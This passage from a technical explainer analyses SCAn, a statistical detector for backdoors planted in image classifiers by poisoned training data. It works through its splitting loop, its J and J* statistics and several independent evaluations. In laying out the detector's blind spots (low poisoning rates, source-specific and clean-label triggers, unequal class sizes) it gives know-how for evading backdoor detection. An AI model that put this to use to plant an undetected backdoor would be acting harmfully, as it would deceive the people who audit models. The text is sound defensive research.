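Robust estimation needs a lot of data, however. Hayase and colleagues cite a guarantee from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) that assumes the clean data are Gaussian and requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the corrupt share of the data. The network that Hayase and colleagues used had 4,096-dimensional representations, so d² alone is about 17 million, while each class had 5,000 pictures.

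This is why SPECTRE first reduces the data to k dimensions, but the right k varies. For one backdoor, SPECTRE worked only with k at 55 or below, and for another it needed at least 85. The reduced data may not include the gap if k is too small, and the robust estimate fails if k is too large. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values and keep the one that produces the highest average score. In their experiments, this removed 98.2 percent of triggered pictures on average and 87.1 percent in the worst case. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5 percent on average and none in the worst case.

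*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved, in a simplified setting, that a training scheme using SPECTRE as its filter prevents a network from learning a backdoor.

SPECTRE requires no clean set, and it does not assume that all classes vary alike because it estimates a covariance for each class. But the examiner has to supply a figure for the share of triggered inputs, and each class has to be large. Six photographs of a person would not be enough for SPECTRE, but SCAn can handle a class that small if the examiner has clean photographs of other people and they vary in a similar way.

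### Whether the assumptions hold

The numbers in a real representation can't be exactly Gaussian. In the street-sign network, the 512 units replace any negative value with zero, so their outputs are never negative and many can be exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian distribution always extends below zero. This mismatch matters in practice if it is large enough to change whether the test flags a class.

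*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tested the assumption with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether values fit a normal distribution. In a network whose backdoor used input-specific triggers, about 60 percent of the features failed at the 95 percent confidence level. If all the features were normally distributed, about 5 percent would fail by chance. The paper concludes that Gaussian models, including those of SCAn and SPECTRE, are untenable for such backdoors.

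The check shows that the Gaussian model is wrong in detail, but it is weaker evidence about how well SCAn detects backdoors. With enough data, the Shapiro–Wilk test rejects normality even when the departures are slight, and the share of features that fail doesn't measure how large the departures are. The result also doesn't show that input-specific triggers caused them, which would require the same test on a network with an ordinary backdoor or none. The paper cites earlier work which found that the features of neural networks need not be Gaussian. SCAn did well in the same paper's experiments with fixed triggers, so some departure from normality may be harmless. Tang and colleagues take SCAn's success at detection as evidence that the Gaussian model is a good description, which is also an indirect inference.

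Hayase and colleagues attribute SPECTRE's failures at large k to clean data that are "not well-behaved" in lower-variance directions, where extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Since short gaps are easiest to detect in these directions, the Gaussian model may be least accurate where SCAn most depends on it.

The assumption that all classes vary equally is more plausible for some tasks than for others. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for tasks where the same kinds of change affect every class, and give face and traffic-sign recognition as examples. All faces can smile or turn, and all traffic signs are flat, rigid objects photographed outdoors.

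Classes of general objects have less in common. Dogs differ in breed and posture, while pictures of planes differ in the type of aircraft and in whether it is flying or on the ground. There is no obvious reason for these differences to have the same covariance. On ImageNet, the target class still scored far above the others, so SCAn can tolerate some difference in covariance between classes. A filter for toxic comments is a harder case, because its "non-toxic" class includes everything people write without being abusive. Tang and colleagues did not test SCAn on text.

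Even faces do not fit the assumption perfectly. Some people in MegaFace appear both as babies and as adults, and age changes a face much more than a smile does. Their photographs therefore form two groups even without a trigger. Tang and colleagues found that these classes scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the infected ones.

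## Second step: split each class in two and test the split

SCAn's first three steps find one centre for each class. The fourth step splits every class into two groups, as if the class were infected, and the fifth measures how much better two groups fit the pictures than one. Like 2-means, SCAn splits even a clean class in two, so the examiner also needs to know how much the fit would improve for a clean class.

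### The splitting loop

If the examiner knew which pictures carried the yellow note, they could compute the two centres directly. If they knew the two centres, they could sort the pictures. They know neither, so Tang and colleagues start from a guess and improve it:

1. Assign every picture in the class to group 1 or group 2 at random.
2. Compute the centres of the two groups, μ₁ and μ₂, with the same identity formula that gave the centre of the whole class.
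3. Find the direction that best separates the groups.
4. Reassign each picture according to its position along that direction.
5. Repeat from the second instruction until the groups stop changing.

The third instruction uses linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two labelled groups. It looks for the direction v that maximises Fisher's ratio:

FLD(v) = (v · (μ₁ − μ₂))² / (vᵀ(S₁ + S₂)v),

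where S₁ and S₂ are the covariance matrices of the groups. The ratio is large when the centres lie far apart along v and the pictures in each group lie close together. The examiner can't estimate S₁ and S₂ reliably while the groups are still guesses, so Tang and colleagues replace both with S_ε, the within-class covariance from the clean set. The best direction is then

v = S_ε⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

This replacement relies on the universal variation assumption, which does not cover triggered inputs. The representations of stop signs with a note may well spread differently from those of ordinary signs, because they depend partly on the note. An error in S₂ shifts the boundary between the groups, which does little harm if the gap between them is wide.

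### Assigning each picture to the nearer centre

The fourth instruction amounts to a simple rule: assign each picture to the nearer centre, measuring distance in units of ordinary variation. This measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Between a representation r and a centre μ, it is

D(r, μ) = √((r − μ)ᵀ S_ε⁻¹ (r − μ)).

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between two points. In several dimensions, a difference counts for less in directions where clean pictures vary a lot.

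In the earlier two-dimensional example, the variances were 100 (lighting) and 1. If the two centres are at (0, 0) and (20, 5), a picture at (16, 1) is 16.0 units from the first centre and 5.7 from the second in ordinary distance. In Mahalanobis distance, it is 1.9 from the first and 4.0 from the second, so it belongs to the first group. It differs from the first centre mostly in lighting, which has the larger variance.

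A little algebra connects this rule to the direction v. A picture is nearer to μ₁ than to μ₂ exactly when

v · r > t, where t = ½(μ₁ᵀS_ε⁻¹μ₁ − μ₂ᵀS_ε⁻¹μ₂).

Tang and colleagues print this inequality the other way round, assigning a picture to group 1 when v · r is less than t. A numerical example confirms that the printed version is reversed. In one dimension with variance 1, centres at 0 and 6 give v = −6 and t = −18. A picture at 1 has v · r = −6, which is greater than −18, so the printed rule puts it in the group centred at 6, even though it is closer to 0.

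The slip in the printed rule only swaps the names of the two groups and leaves the boundary between them in the right place. The next round recomputes the centres and swaps the names again, so a program that followed the printed rule would keep finding the same two groups, but the labels would never settle. A working program must therefore have used the correct rule or handled the swap in some other way, so the mistake is probably confined to the printed formula.

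With plain averages as centres, the corrected loop is the 2-means algorithm from Activation Clustering, applied after rescaling the representations by S_ε. The rescaling matters because k-means and two other standard outlier methods all produced many false positives when Tang and colleagues applied them directly to the representations of a class infected through a source-specific backdoor.

The loop shares two weaknesses with 2-means. First, its result can depend on the random start, so it may stop at a split that is not the best one. The usual remedy is to run it several times and keep the best result, but the published description mentions only one start. Second, the boundary lies halfway between the two centres, even when the groups differ in size. Suppose that a class has 900 native and 100 triggered inputs whose centres are only two standard deviations apart. The boundary would put about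 143 native inputs in the second group with only 84 triggered ones. The next round would compute a centre from this mixture and move the split further from the true groups.

### What J measures

After the loop stops, the examiner compares two hypotheses about the class. Under the null hypothesis, all its representations come from one Gaussian distribution with centre μₜ. Under the alternative, they come from two Gaussians with centres μ₁ and μ₂. All three distributions have the covariance S_ε. The statistic J is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the data under the alternative divided by its density under the null hypothesis.

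The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre. Because all the distributions have the same covariance, the constants cancel, and

J = Σ [D(r, μₜ)² − D(r, μ_c)²],

where the sum runs over all pictures in the class and μ_c is the centre of the group to which the loop assigned the picture. J is therefore the amount by which the total squared distance falls when the class gets two centres instead of one.

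A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. It has one dimension and a variance of 1, so Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance, and it uses plain averages as centres. A class has six pictures with representations

0, 1, −1, 0, 5, 7.

Suppose the random start puts 0, −1 and 5 in one group and 1, 0 and 7 in the other. The centres are 1.33 and 2.67, and the boundary lies halfway between them, at 2. Reassigning the pictures puts 0, 1, −1 and 0 in the first group and 5 and 7 in the second. The centres move to 0 and 6, and the boundary moves to 3. No picture changes group this time, so the loop stops.

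With one centre, at 2, the squared distances are 4, 1, 9, 4, 9 and 25, for a total of 52. With two centres, they are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. Hence

J = 52 − 4 = 48.

A clean class might have the representations −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Its single centre is 0, and the squared distances add up to 4. The loop splits the class anyway, for instance into the two pictures at −1 and the other four, whose centre is 0.5. The total falls to 1, so J = 3. J is positive even though the class has no second group, because the loop searches for a division that reduces the distances.

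### From J to J*

SCAn decides which values of J are suspicious by comparing the classes with one another. It subtracts the median J of all classes from each class's J and divides the result by a robust measure of spread. This measure is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the classes' distances from the median J. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The result is

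J* = |J − median(J)| / (1.4826 × MAD).

Medians work better here than the ordinary mean and standard deviation. An infected class would raise the mean and standard deviation, which would make its own value look less extreme, but one extreme value hardly changes a median as long as fewer than half the classes are infected.

For seven classes with J values of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 48, also invented, the median is 4 and the MAD is 1:

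| J | Distance from the median | J* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 48 | 44 | 29.7 |

Tang and colleagues consider a class infected when J* exceeds e² (about 7.39), which is 2 on the logarithmic scale of their plots. In the example, only the last class exceeds this threshold.

The formula takes the absolute value, so a class with an unusually low J also gets a high J*. In the table, the class with J = 2 scores the same as the one with J = 6. A low J gives no reason to suspect a second group, and Tang and colleagues say they look for abnormally large values. A program should therefore also check that J is above the median.

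### Why Wilks' theorem does not apply

Tang and colleagues base the test on Samuel Wilks's 1938 theorem about a simple model and a larger one that contains it. If the simple model is true and certain regularity conditions hold, twice the log likelihood ratio follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. Its degrees of freedom, k, equal the number of extra free parameters in the larger model. An examiner could then look up how often a clean class would reach a given J.

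The conditions fail when the larger model is a mixture. The density of a mixture is

(1 − π) f₁ + π f₂,

where π is the share of the second group. If the class has only one group, π may be zero, and then the second centre can be anywhere without changing the density. Or the two centres may coincide, and then π can take any value. In both cases the data cannot determine one of the parameters, while Wilks' theorem requires the estimates to settle on definite values.

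According to *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024), Scott and Symons, and separately Wolfe, pointed out in 1971 that the conditions do not hold for mixtures. Wolfe gave up the chi-squared approximation after running simulations. Ghosh and Sen derived the first correct large-sample result in 1985, and several papers from 2001 and 2002 offered solutions for the Gaussian case.

The correct distribution depends on what the examiner already knows. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), a review, starts with the easiest case, where both components are known and only π is unknown. The ratio is then zero half the time and follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom otherwise. When the components are unknown, the limit is in many cases the supremum of a Gaussian process, the highest point of a random curve. Each point on the curve corresponds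 to a possible position of the second centre, and maximising the likelihood picks the highest point.

*Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models* (2019) treats the setting closest to SCAn's, one multivariate Gaussian against two with the same covariance. If each group could have its own covariance, a group could shrink onto a single picture and make the likelihood arbitrarily large. A common covariance prevents this, but the ordinary theory still fails because the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, is singular. This means that in some direction the data give no information to first order. The paper therefore rewrites the parameters and expands the likelihood to higher order to find the distribution of the ratio.

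*Asymptotic Analysis of the Bayesian Likelihood Ratio for Testing Homogeneity in Normal Mixture Models* (2018) also notes that the ratio does not converge to a chi-squared distribution, and lists several replacements, including a modified likelihood ratio with an added regularising term. The paper uses a Bayesian test, which averages the likelihood over the possible parameter values instead of taking the maximum, and derives the statistic's large-sample distribution for three cases.

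SCAn also differs from this literature in how it computes the likelihood. Tang and colleagues describe the alternative hypothesis as a mixture, but their J contains no shares and no mixture density. It scores each picture only against the group the loop assigned it to. With the same centres, this always gives a likelihood at least as high as the mixture's.

In the invented examples, a true mixture likelihood with shares of two thirds and one third would give the infected class a ratio of about 40.4 instead of 48. For the clean class, it would give exactly 0 instead of 3, because no mixture of Gaussians with variance 1 fits those six numbers better than a single Gaussian. The clean class's positive J therefore comes entirely from assigning each picture to one group.

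### How large J is in a clean class

The calculations below, which are not in the SCAn paper, assume that a clean class is exactly Gaussian with covariance S_ε and that the centres are plain averages.

If a normally distributed class has one dimension and a variance of 1, splitting it at its mean gives two halves whose centres lie √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 on either side of the mean. The average squared distance from a picture to its centre falls from 1 to 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 when each picture is measured from its own half's centre, so J is about 0.64 per picture, or about 573 for 900 pictures. Under Wilks' theorem, J would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose average is 1 whatever the size of the class.

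If the representations have 512 dimensions and the two groups were fixed before anyone saw them, J for a clean class would follow a chi-squared distribution with 512 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. But the loop chooses the groups to fit the representations, which raises J. Even if it only split the class at its mean along one arbitrary direction, that direction would contribute about 0.64 per picture, and the other 511 would contribute 511 in total. A clean class of 900 pictures would then have a J of about 1,084, almost 18 standard deviations above the chi-squared mean. The loop can also search for a better direction, which raises J further. A test that used the chi-squared distribution to set its threshold would therefore report every clean class as infected.

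SCAn avoids this result because J* compares the classes with one another. Tang and colleagues compute J* after converting J into (J − k)/√(2k), which is approximately standard normal if J is chi-squared and k is large. If k is the same for all classes, J* doesn't depend on it, because subtracting k moves every value and the median by the same amount, and dividing by √(2k) shrinks the deviations and the MAD by the same factor. In the table above, the last class scores 29.7 whether k is 50 or 50,000.

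Because of this cancellation, the value of k has no effect on which classes SCAn reports, provided that it is the same for all of them. Tang and colleagues write that k may be as large as tens of thousands. In the street-sign network, the alternative hypothesis has one more centre than the null hypothesis, and therefore 512 more parameters, since the covariance is fixed. Counting a group label for each picture as a parameter would add about 900 for an average class, and the total would still be far below tens of thousands.

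The decision is therefore an outlier test, which checks whether splitting improves the fit unusually much for one class. It works if clean classes have similar values of J, but differences in class size are one reason they may not. Under the same assumptions, a clean class of 200 pictures would have a J of about 640 and one of 2,000 pictures about 1,780, even though neither contains a second group.

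Unequal class sizes can cause false alarms. Suppose seven clean classes have 800, 850, 900, 900, 950, 1,000 and 2,000 pictures, and J follows these estimates exactly. The largest class then has a J* of 14.8, about twice the threshold. Unequal sizes can also hide an infected class. If the sizes are spread evenly between 200 and 2,000, the MAD is so large that a class's J has to exceed the median by about 3,100 before SCAn reports the class.

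The published formula for J has no correction for class size, and BackdoorBench's documentation lists none for its version of SCAn. A program may still apply an undocumented correction, so an examiner has to check the code. Dividing J by the number of pictures would overcorrect in 512 dimensions, because the 511 that the other directions add to J does not grow with the class. J per picture would be about 3.2 for a class of 200 and about 0.9 for a class of 2,000, so small classes would look suspicious instead of large ones. The problem hardly arises in a dataset such as CIFAR-10, whose classes are all the same size.

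The spread of a class also affects J. If a clean class has twice the ordinary standard deviation in some direction, splitting it along that direction contributes four times as much to J. A class where a tenth of the pictures are triggered and lie six standard deviations from the rest gains about 3.2 per picture from the split, as does a single Gaussian with 2.26 times the ordinary standard deviation. Two narrow groups and one wide group can therefore produce the same J, although only the two narrow groups would suggest a backdoor. The examiner has to look at the pictures in the two groups to tell which is present.

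### An error rate of one in a billion

Tang and colleagues state that when J* exceeds e² (about 7.39), the examiner can reject the null hypothesis with a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁹. By that figure, SCAn should wrongly report fewer than one clean class in a billion. The figure is conservative if J* for a clean class follows a standard normal distribution, because such a variable lies more than 7.39 from zero with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³.

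But J* is not guaranteed to be normal so far from its centre. Tang and colleagues argue that a chi-squared distribution with more than 50 degrees of freedom is close enough to normal. That is reasonable near the middle of the distribution, but the extreme tail converges much more slowly. With 50 degrees of freedom, a chi-squared variable lies more than 7.39 standard deviations above its mean with a probability of roughly 3 in 100 million, about 30 times the stated limit. With 512 degrees of freedom, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ and the claim would hold. Both calculations wrongly assume that J is chi-squared.

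The number of classes matters too, because SCAn estimates the median and the MAD from the same few J values it then tests. With two classes, both values are equally far from the median, so J* is always 0.67 and SCAn can never report either class. In one experiment with two classes, dogs and fish, Tang and colleagues compared the values of J directly. With three clean classes whose J values are independent and exactly normal, two values often lie so close together that the MAD is tiny, and J* exceeds e² for one of the classes about 14 percent of the time. The error rate falls as the number of classes grows, but with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 it would still be far above one in a billion.

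With the 647,608 classes of MegaFace, the estimates of the median and the MAD are precise, but the tail of the distribution matters more. An error rate of one in a billion per class would give almost no false alarms, while one in 10,000 would give about 65. Only measurements on real clean classes can show which is closer to the actual rate.

For source-specific backdoors on GTSRB, Tang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.15 percent, or about one clean class in 670, at the threshold that catches 95 percent of infected classes. That threshold may not be e², so the figure doesn't directly contradict the claim, but it does show that some clean classes score as high as the lowest-scoring infected ones.

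The choice of threshold mattered little in most of their tests, because J* was orders of magnitude higher for the target class than for the uninfected classes across three datasets and four triggers. These results support the threshold better than the theorem does, but only for datasets and networks like those tested. For a new network, an examiner could draw artificial clean classes of the right sizes from a Gaussian with covariance S_ε, run the splitting loop on them, and record the values of J. This would account for class size and for the way the loop chooses the groups, but not for real classes that depart from the Gaussian model.

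## Running the test on a training set and on live inputs

An examiner can use J* offline to test a complete training set at once and get a list of infected classes. The operator of a service can also use it online, testing each picture as it arrives to decide whether to accept it. The covariances and the splitting loop are the same in both cases, but an offline false alarm concerns a whole class, while an online false alarm concerns a single picture.

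### Examining a training set

Suppose a company has a training set of street signs and a network trained on it. To check the set offline, the company would run SCAn's five steps with the training set as the suspect data and get a list of infected classes. It would then inspect the suspect group in each infected class, remove the triggered pictures and retrain the network.

Tang and colleagues measured how well SCAn detects infected classes. Removing the suspect group is the natural next step, since the loop has already sorted the pictures into groups and the alternative is to discard the whole class.

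The company still has to decide which of the two groups is suspect. The clean set is a safer guide than group size. If most clean speed-limit signs lie closer to the centre of group 1, then group 2 is the one to inspect. Choosing the smaller group is a reasonable guess when triggered pictures are rare, but triggered pictures can outnumber native ones. In a dataset with 500 pictures per class, 1,000 triggered pictures would make up two thirds of the infected class.

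### Examining live inputs

For online use, Tang and colleagues first estimate the covariances and split the classes using only the clean set. When a new picture arrives, the network labels it, and the program adds the picture's representation to the pool for that label. The program then reruns the splitting loop on that pool and recomputes J*. It flags the picture if J* for the class is above e² and the picture is in the group that contains fewer clean images.

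Suppose the "speed limit" pool holds 23 clean pictures, 100 genuine signs from live traffic and 60 stop signs with yellow notes. If the loop separates them correctly, one group has 123 pictures, including all the clean ones, and the other has the 60 stop signs. The program flags the next stop sign with a note because it joins the group of 60. A genuine speed-limit sign joins the other group and passes, even though its class is infected. A pool with too few triggered inputs doesn't produce a high J*, so the earliest triggered inputs get through.

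*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* gives a slightly different rule, in which the program flags a picture that falls into the smaller group. The difference matters in the paper's experiments, which used 4,000 test pictures, half of them with triggers. On GTSRB, the 2,000 clean pictures are spread over 43 classes, about 47 per class on average, so the triggered pictures would soon form the larger group in the target class. The smaller-group rule would then flag clean pictures and accept triggered ones. SCAn found most of the triggered pictures in these experiments, so the program probably did count clean images.

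Live inputs also make the problem of unequal class sizes worse, because a camera on a motorway records far more speed-limit signs than stop signs. If J* for a common class rose above the threshold only because the class had more images, the program would start flagging every new image that fell in the group with fewer clean images.

### The 2021 evaluation

To compare SCAn with other detectors, Tang and colleagues trained backdoored networks on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, they made each of the 43 classes the target in turn and used 32 triggers for each, with four patterns in eight random positions. This gave 1,376 networks with source-agnostic backdoors and as many with source-specific ones. The same design on CIFAR-10 gave 320 networks of each type. Each source-specific backdoor used 800 triggered training images on GTSRB or 1,000 on CIFAR-10, about 2 percent of the training set. SCAn's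 clean set was 1,000 random test images.

The offline comparison included Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse, and the online one included STRIP and SentiNet. STRIP overlays an input on random clean images and treats it as suspicious if the network's prediction hardly changes. SentiNet cuts out the part of a picture that matters most for its label, pastes it onto other pictures and checks whether the network gives them that label too.

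The table gives each detector's false positive rate, in percent, at the threshold at which it detects 95 percent of infected classes (offline) or triggered inputs (online).

| Detector | GTSRB, source-agnostic | GTSRB, source-specific | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn, offline | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation Clustering | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 21.1 |
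| Neural Cleanse | 9.4 | 95.3 | 5.36 | 92.5 |
| SCAn, online | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| STRIP | 1.82 | 75.4 | 0 | 21.6 |
| SentiNet | 0.08 | 82.6 | 0 | 85.9 |

SCAn had little advantage against source-agnostic backdoors. Activation Clustering matched it offline, and SentiNet had fewer false alarms online. The differences were large for source-specific backdoors. Each GTSRB network has 42 clean classes, and Activation Clustering wrongly flagged about 33 of them, a false positive rate of 77.5 percent. SCAn's rate was 0.15 percent, or one false alarm in about 16 networks.

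The older detectors were at a disadvantage here because most of them look for a trigger that works on any picture. When STRIP overlays a triggered stop sign on another picture, for example, a source-specific trigger works reliably only if the mixture still looks enough like a stop sign. Tang and colleagues say STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 because random overlays come from the source class more often with ten classes than with the 43 in GTSRB. When they helped STRIP by using overlays from the source class only, its false positive rate on GTSRB fell to 54.2 percent, still far too high to be useful. They also helped SentiNet by assuming that it had already located the trigger correctly.

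"Demon in the Variant", the SCAn paper, also tested ABS, a detector that looks for single neurons that respond strongly to a trigger. ABS judges whole networks, and its program worked only on CIFAR-10. At the threshold that caught 95 percent of the networks with source-specific backdoors, it also flagged 64.3 percent of 320 clean networks. In a separate test, the trigger was a fixed, faint Hello Kitty image covering the whole picture, and SCAn still detected the infected class.

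SCAn's online results look almost as good as its offline ones, but they depend on how common triggered inputs are, and half of the test pictures carried a trigger. If only one live input in 1,000 carried one, and SCAn performed as in the table for source-specific backdoors on GTSRB, it would raise about three false alarms and one correct one per 1,000 inputs, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real.

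The false positives may also be concentrated in one class, because SCAn flags a picture only if J* is high for its label. A false positive rate of 0.32 percent is about six of the 2,000 benign test pictures. If all six had the target label, and the target class was of average size, SCAn would have flagged about one in seven of the genuine signs in that class. Catching more triggered inputs also produces more false positives. At a true positive rate of 99.5 percent, the online false positive rate on GTSRB rose to 1.82 percent, while the offline rate rose only to 0.19 percent.

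### A second implementation

The same researchers designed SCAn, the source-specific backdoors and the comparison, so tests by other groups are stronger evidence. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* rewrote SCAn in another programming framework from the original MATLAB code. For source-agnostic backdoors with fixed triggers, it tested 172 GTSRB and 40 CIFAR-10 networks. SCAn reached an offline F1 of 96.2 percent on GTSRB and 91.4 percent on CIFAR-10. The paper's own detector scored slightly higher, at 96.8 and 92.7 percent, and Activation Clustering scored lower, at 92.5 and 79.1 percent. SCAn did far worse with input-specific triggers.

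These F1 scores seem to conflict with the false positive rates of zero in the table mostly because F1 is a different measure. On GTSRB, the reported recall and precision correspond to detecting 165 of the 172 infected classes, with six false alarms among 7,224 clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.08 percent. On CIFAR-10, they correspond to detecting 37 of 40 infected classes, with four false alarms among 360 clean ones, or 1.1 percent. A higher rate is to be expected on CIFAR-10, where the test has to estimate the median and the MAD from only ten classes.

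The threshold may account for some of the remaining difference. Tang and colleagues chose it afterward to catch 95 percent of infected classes. Their result shows that infected classes scored higher than clean ones, but it doesn't show how often a fixed threshold of e² would have separated them. An examiner with a single suspect network can't choose the threshold this way, so a test with a fixed threshold is closer to practice.

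The two evaluations disagree more about SCAn's online performance. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, SCAn had an F1 of 91.4 percent on GTSRB, with 88.0 percent recall and 95.1 percent precision. With 2,000 triggered and 2,000 benign pictures, that means about 240 missed triggers and 91 false alarms. The false positive rate was therefore about 4.5 percent, while Tang and colleagues reported 0.20 percent at a higher recall. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* attributes SCAn's weaker online performance to its need to accumulate triggered inputs. But Tang and colleagues estimated that about 50 are enough, which would explain only 2.5 of the 12 percentage points of missed triggers. The network was also deeper (PreActResNet18), and the new program may have behaved differently from the original.

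### Finding the class but not the pictures

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, tested SCAn on GTSRB in a setting very close to the original, with the same kind of network, 512-number representations and 800 triggered pictures. For source-specific backdoors, SCAn found 96.7 percent of infected classes but also flagged 4.8 percent of clean ones, or about two per network. That false positive rate is some 30 times the one Tang and colleagues reported. The choice of threshold can't explain the gap, because the true positive rates are nearly the same. The remaining explanations are differences in the clean set, the training or the program.

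Wang and colleagues also checked how well the two groups within an infected class matched the triggered and native pictures. On GTSRB, the suspect group contained only 33.4 percent of the triggered pictures and 52.2 percent of the native ones. Removing it would leave about 530 triggered pictures in the training data, more than the 200 that were enough to plant a working backdoor in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

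A random half of the class would have contained more of the triggered pictures. The program may have taken the wrong group as the suspect one, but the other group would have contained 66.6 percent of the triggered pictures and 47.8 percent of the native ones, which is still a poor result. Activation Clustering did much better on the same task, with 82.9 percent of the triggered pictures and 16.5 percent of the native ones in its suspect group, so the pictures could be separated fairly well. The loop may have started badly and settled on a split along some ordinary difference, such as lighting.

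SCAn can still report the right class after such a split. Triggered pictures make the class more spread out, which raises J even if the two groups don't separate triggered pictures from clean ones. So even when SCAn correctly reports an infected class, the suspect group may not be worth removing. The examiner should look at the pictures in that group or, as Chen and colleagues suggest for Activation Clustering, train a network without them and check how it labels them.

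### Results from 2026

The most recent independent test comes from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*. They ran SCAn and seven other existing detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 30 clean pictures per class. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and Tiny ImageNet has 200, with 500 training pictures per class in both. They tested 30 combinations of dataset and attack and averaged each result over ten runs.

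SCAn identified the infected class in 17 of the 30 combinations. In those, it found 90 to 100 percent of the triggered pictures, and its false positive rate rounded to 0.00 percent. When SCAn found the class, the loop therefore separated the triggered pictures from the clean ones almost perfectly, which differs sharply from the result of Wang and colleagues.

Six of the 30 combinations used attacks that leave the labels correct, and SCAn detected one of them. In these attacks, the altered pictures belong to the target class, so the class is not a mixture of two kinds of object. SCAn detected 16 of the other 24 combinations, in which the altered pictures came from other classes and had the wrong label.

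The share of triggered pictures goes a long way towards explaining which of the 24 it found:

| Dataset | Triggered share of the training set | Infected classes found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 3 of 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1–2% | 1 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 1–5% | 12 of 13 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | below 1% | 0 of 3 |

For example, SCAn missed a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10 when triggered pictures made up 1 percent of the training set, but found it on Tiny ImageNet at the same percentage. That 1 percent adds 500 pictures to a target class of 5,000 on CIFAR-10, but 1,000 pictures to a target class of 500 on Tiny ImageNet, tripling the size of the class.

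A class this large can stand out because of its size alone. By the estimate in the previous section, J is about 830 for a clean class of 500 pictures in 512 dimensions and about 1,470 for one of 1,500. If all the other classes have 500 pictures, a J of 1,470 would be an extreme outlier even without a second group. In all 12 successes on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the triggered pictures at least doubled the size of the target class, so an examiner could have found that class by counting labels. SCAn's contribution in these cases was to separate the triggered pictures from the native ones within the class.

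Yang and colleagues also tested a source-specific backdoor on each of the three datasets, and SCAn missed all three. On CIFAR-10, the attack used 1,000 triggered pictures, exactly as in the 2021 evaluation, where SCAn caught 95 percent of infected classes without a false alarm. The poisoning rate can't explain this disagreement, but at least three other differences might:

- **Network.** Yang and colleagues used ResNet-18, which is much deeper than the network with six convolutional layers that Tang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.
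- **Clean data.** Thirty pictures for each of ten classes make 300, compared with 1,000 in 2021. If the representations have 512 numbers, 300 pictures are too few for an invertible covariance matrix.
- **Threshold.** A class can score higher than all the clean ones, as in 2021, and still fall below a fixed threshold.

An experiment that changed one of these at a time could show which matters most. The triggered pictures did leave a detectable trace in the 2026 networks. Yang and colleagues' own detector reconstructs each representation from clean pictures of the same class, subtracts the reconstruction, and looks for a shift that many of the remainders share. It found at least 99.8 percent of the triggered pictures in each of the three source-specific settings, though on CIFAR-10 it also flagged 5.9 percent of the clean ones.

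All three independent tests come from papers that propose a rival detector, and their authors had more reason to tune their own method than to tune SCAn. Neutral comparisons would help, but Abad and colleagues did not include SCAn among the 16 defences they reran. *BackdoorBench* (2024) describes a common code base with 20 attacks and 32 defences, and warns that differences in settings have led to unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions. Its documentation explains how to run its version of SCAn and lists true and false positive rates as the outputs, but gives no results.

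### Running cost

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* measured how long each online detector takes to process one GTSRB picture on a single graphics card. SCAn took 13.58 seconds, SentiNet 0.11 seconds, STRIP 0.04 seconds, and the paper's own detector about 35 millionths of a second. SCAn is slow because it updates the split of a class for every new picture. At that speed, it could process about 6,400 pictures a day, which is far too few for a busy service, and it would be too slow for a car that has to react to a sign.

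The formulas don't seem to require 13.58 seconds. For a class of 900 pictures with 512-number representations, one round of the loop and the calculation of J take a few hundred million multiplications, and a modern graphics card can do trillions per second. Much of the time therefore probably comes from the program or from a large number of rounds. An operator could also save time by assigning each new picture to the nearer of the existing centres and rerunning the loop only once every hundred pictures, but the program would then take longer to react to a new attack.

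Speed matters less offline, but SCAn can be slow when representations are wide. Wang and colleagues report that it took 550 seconds on about 36,000 GTSRB pictures with 512 numbers per representation. It took 11.2 hours on a 20-class subset of ImageNet with only 16,400 pictures, because each representation had 4,096 numbers. The time standard methods take to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so a matrix eight times as wide takes about 512 times as long. Wang and colleagues' own detector took 6 seconds on GTSRB and 124 seconds on the ImageNet subset.

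Tang and colleagues point out that SCAn tests each class once, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. They estimate that if Neural Cleanse were extended to source-specific backdoors, its computation would grow with the square of that number. For the 647,608 people in MegaFace, it would need about 420 billion searches for a trigger.

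## When the test fails although triggered inputs are present

SCAn can miss an infected class even when the examiner has hundreds of triggered inputs from it. An appendix to *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* works out how large J becomes if the splitting loop separates n₁ native from n₂ triggered inputs correctly:

J ≈ n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × D(u₁, u₂)²,

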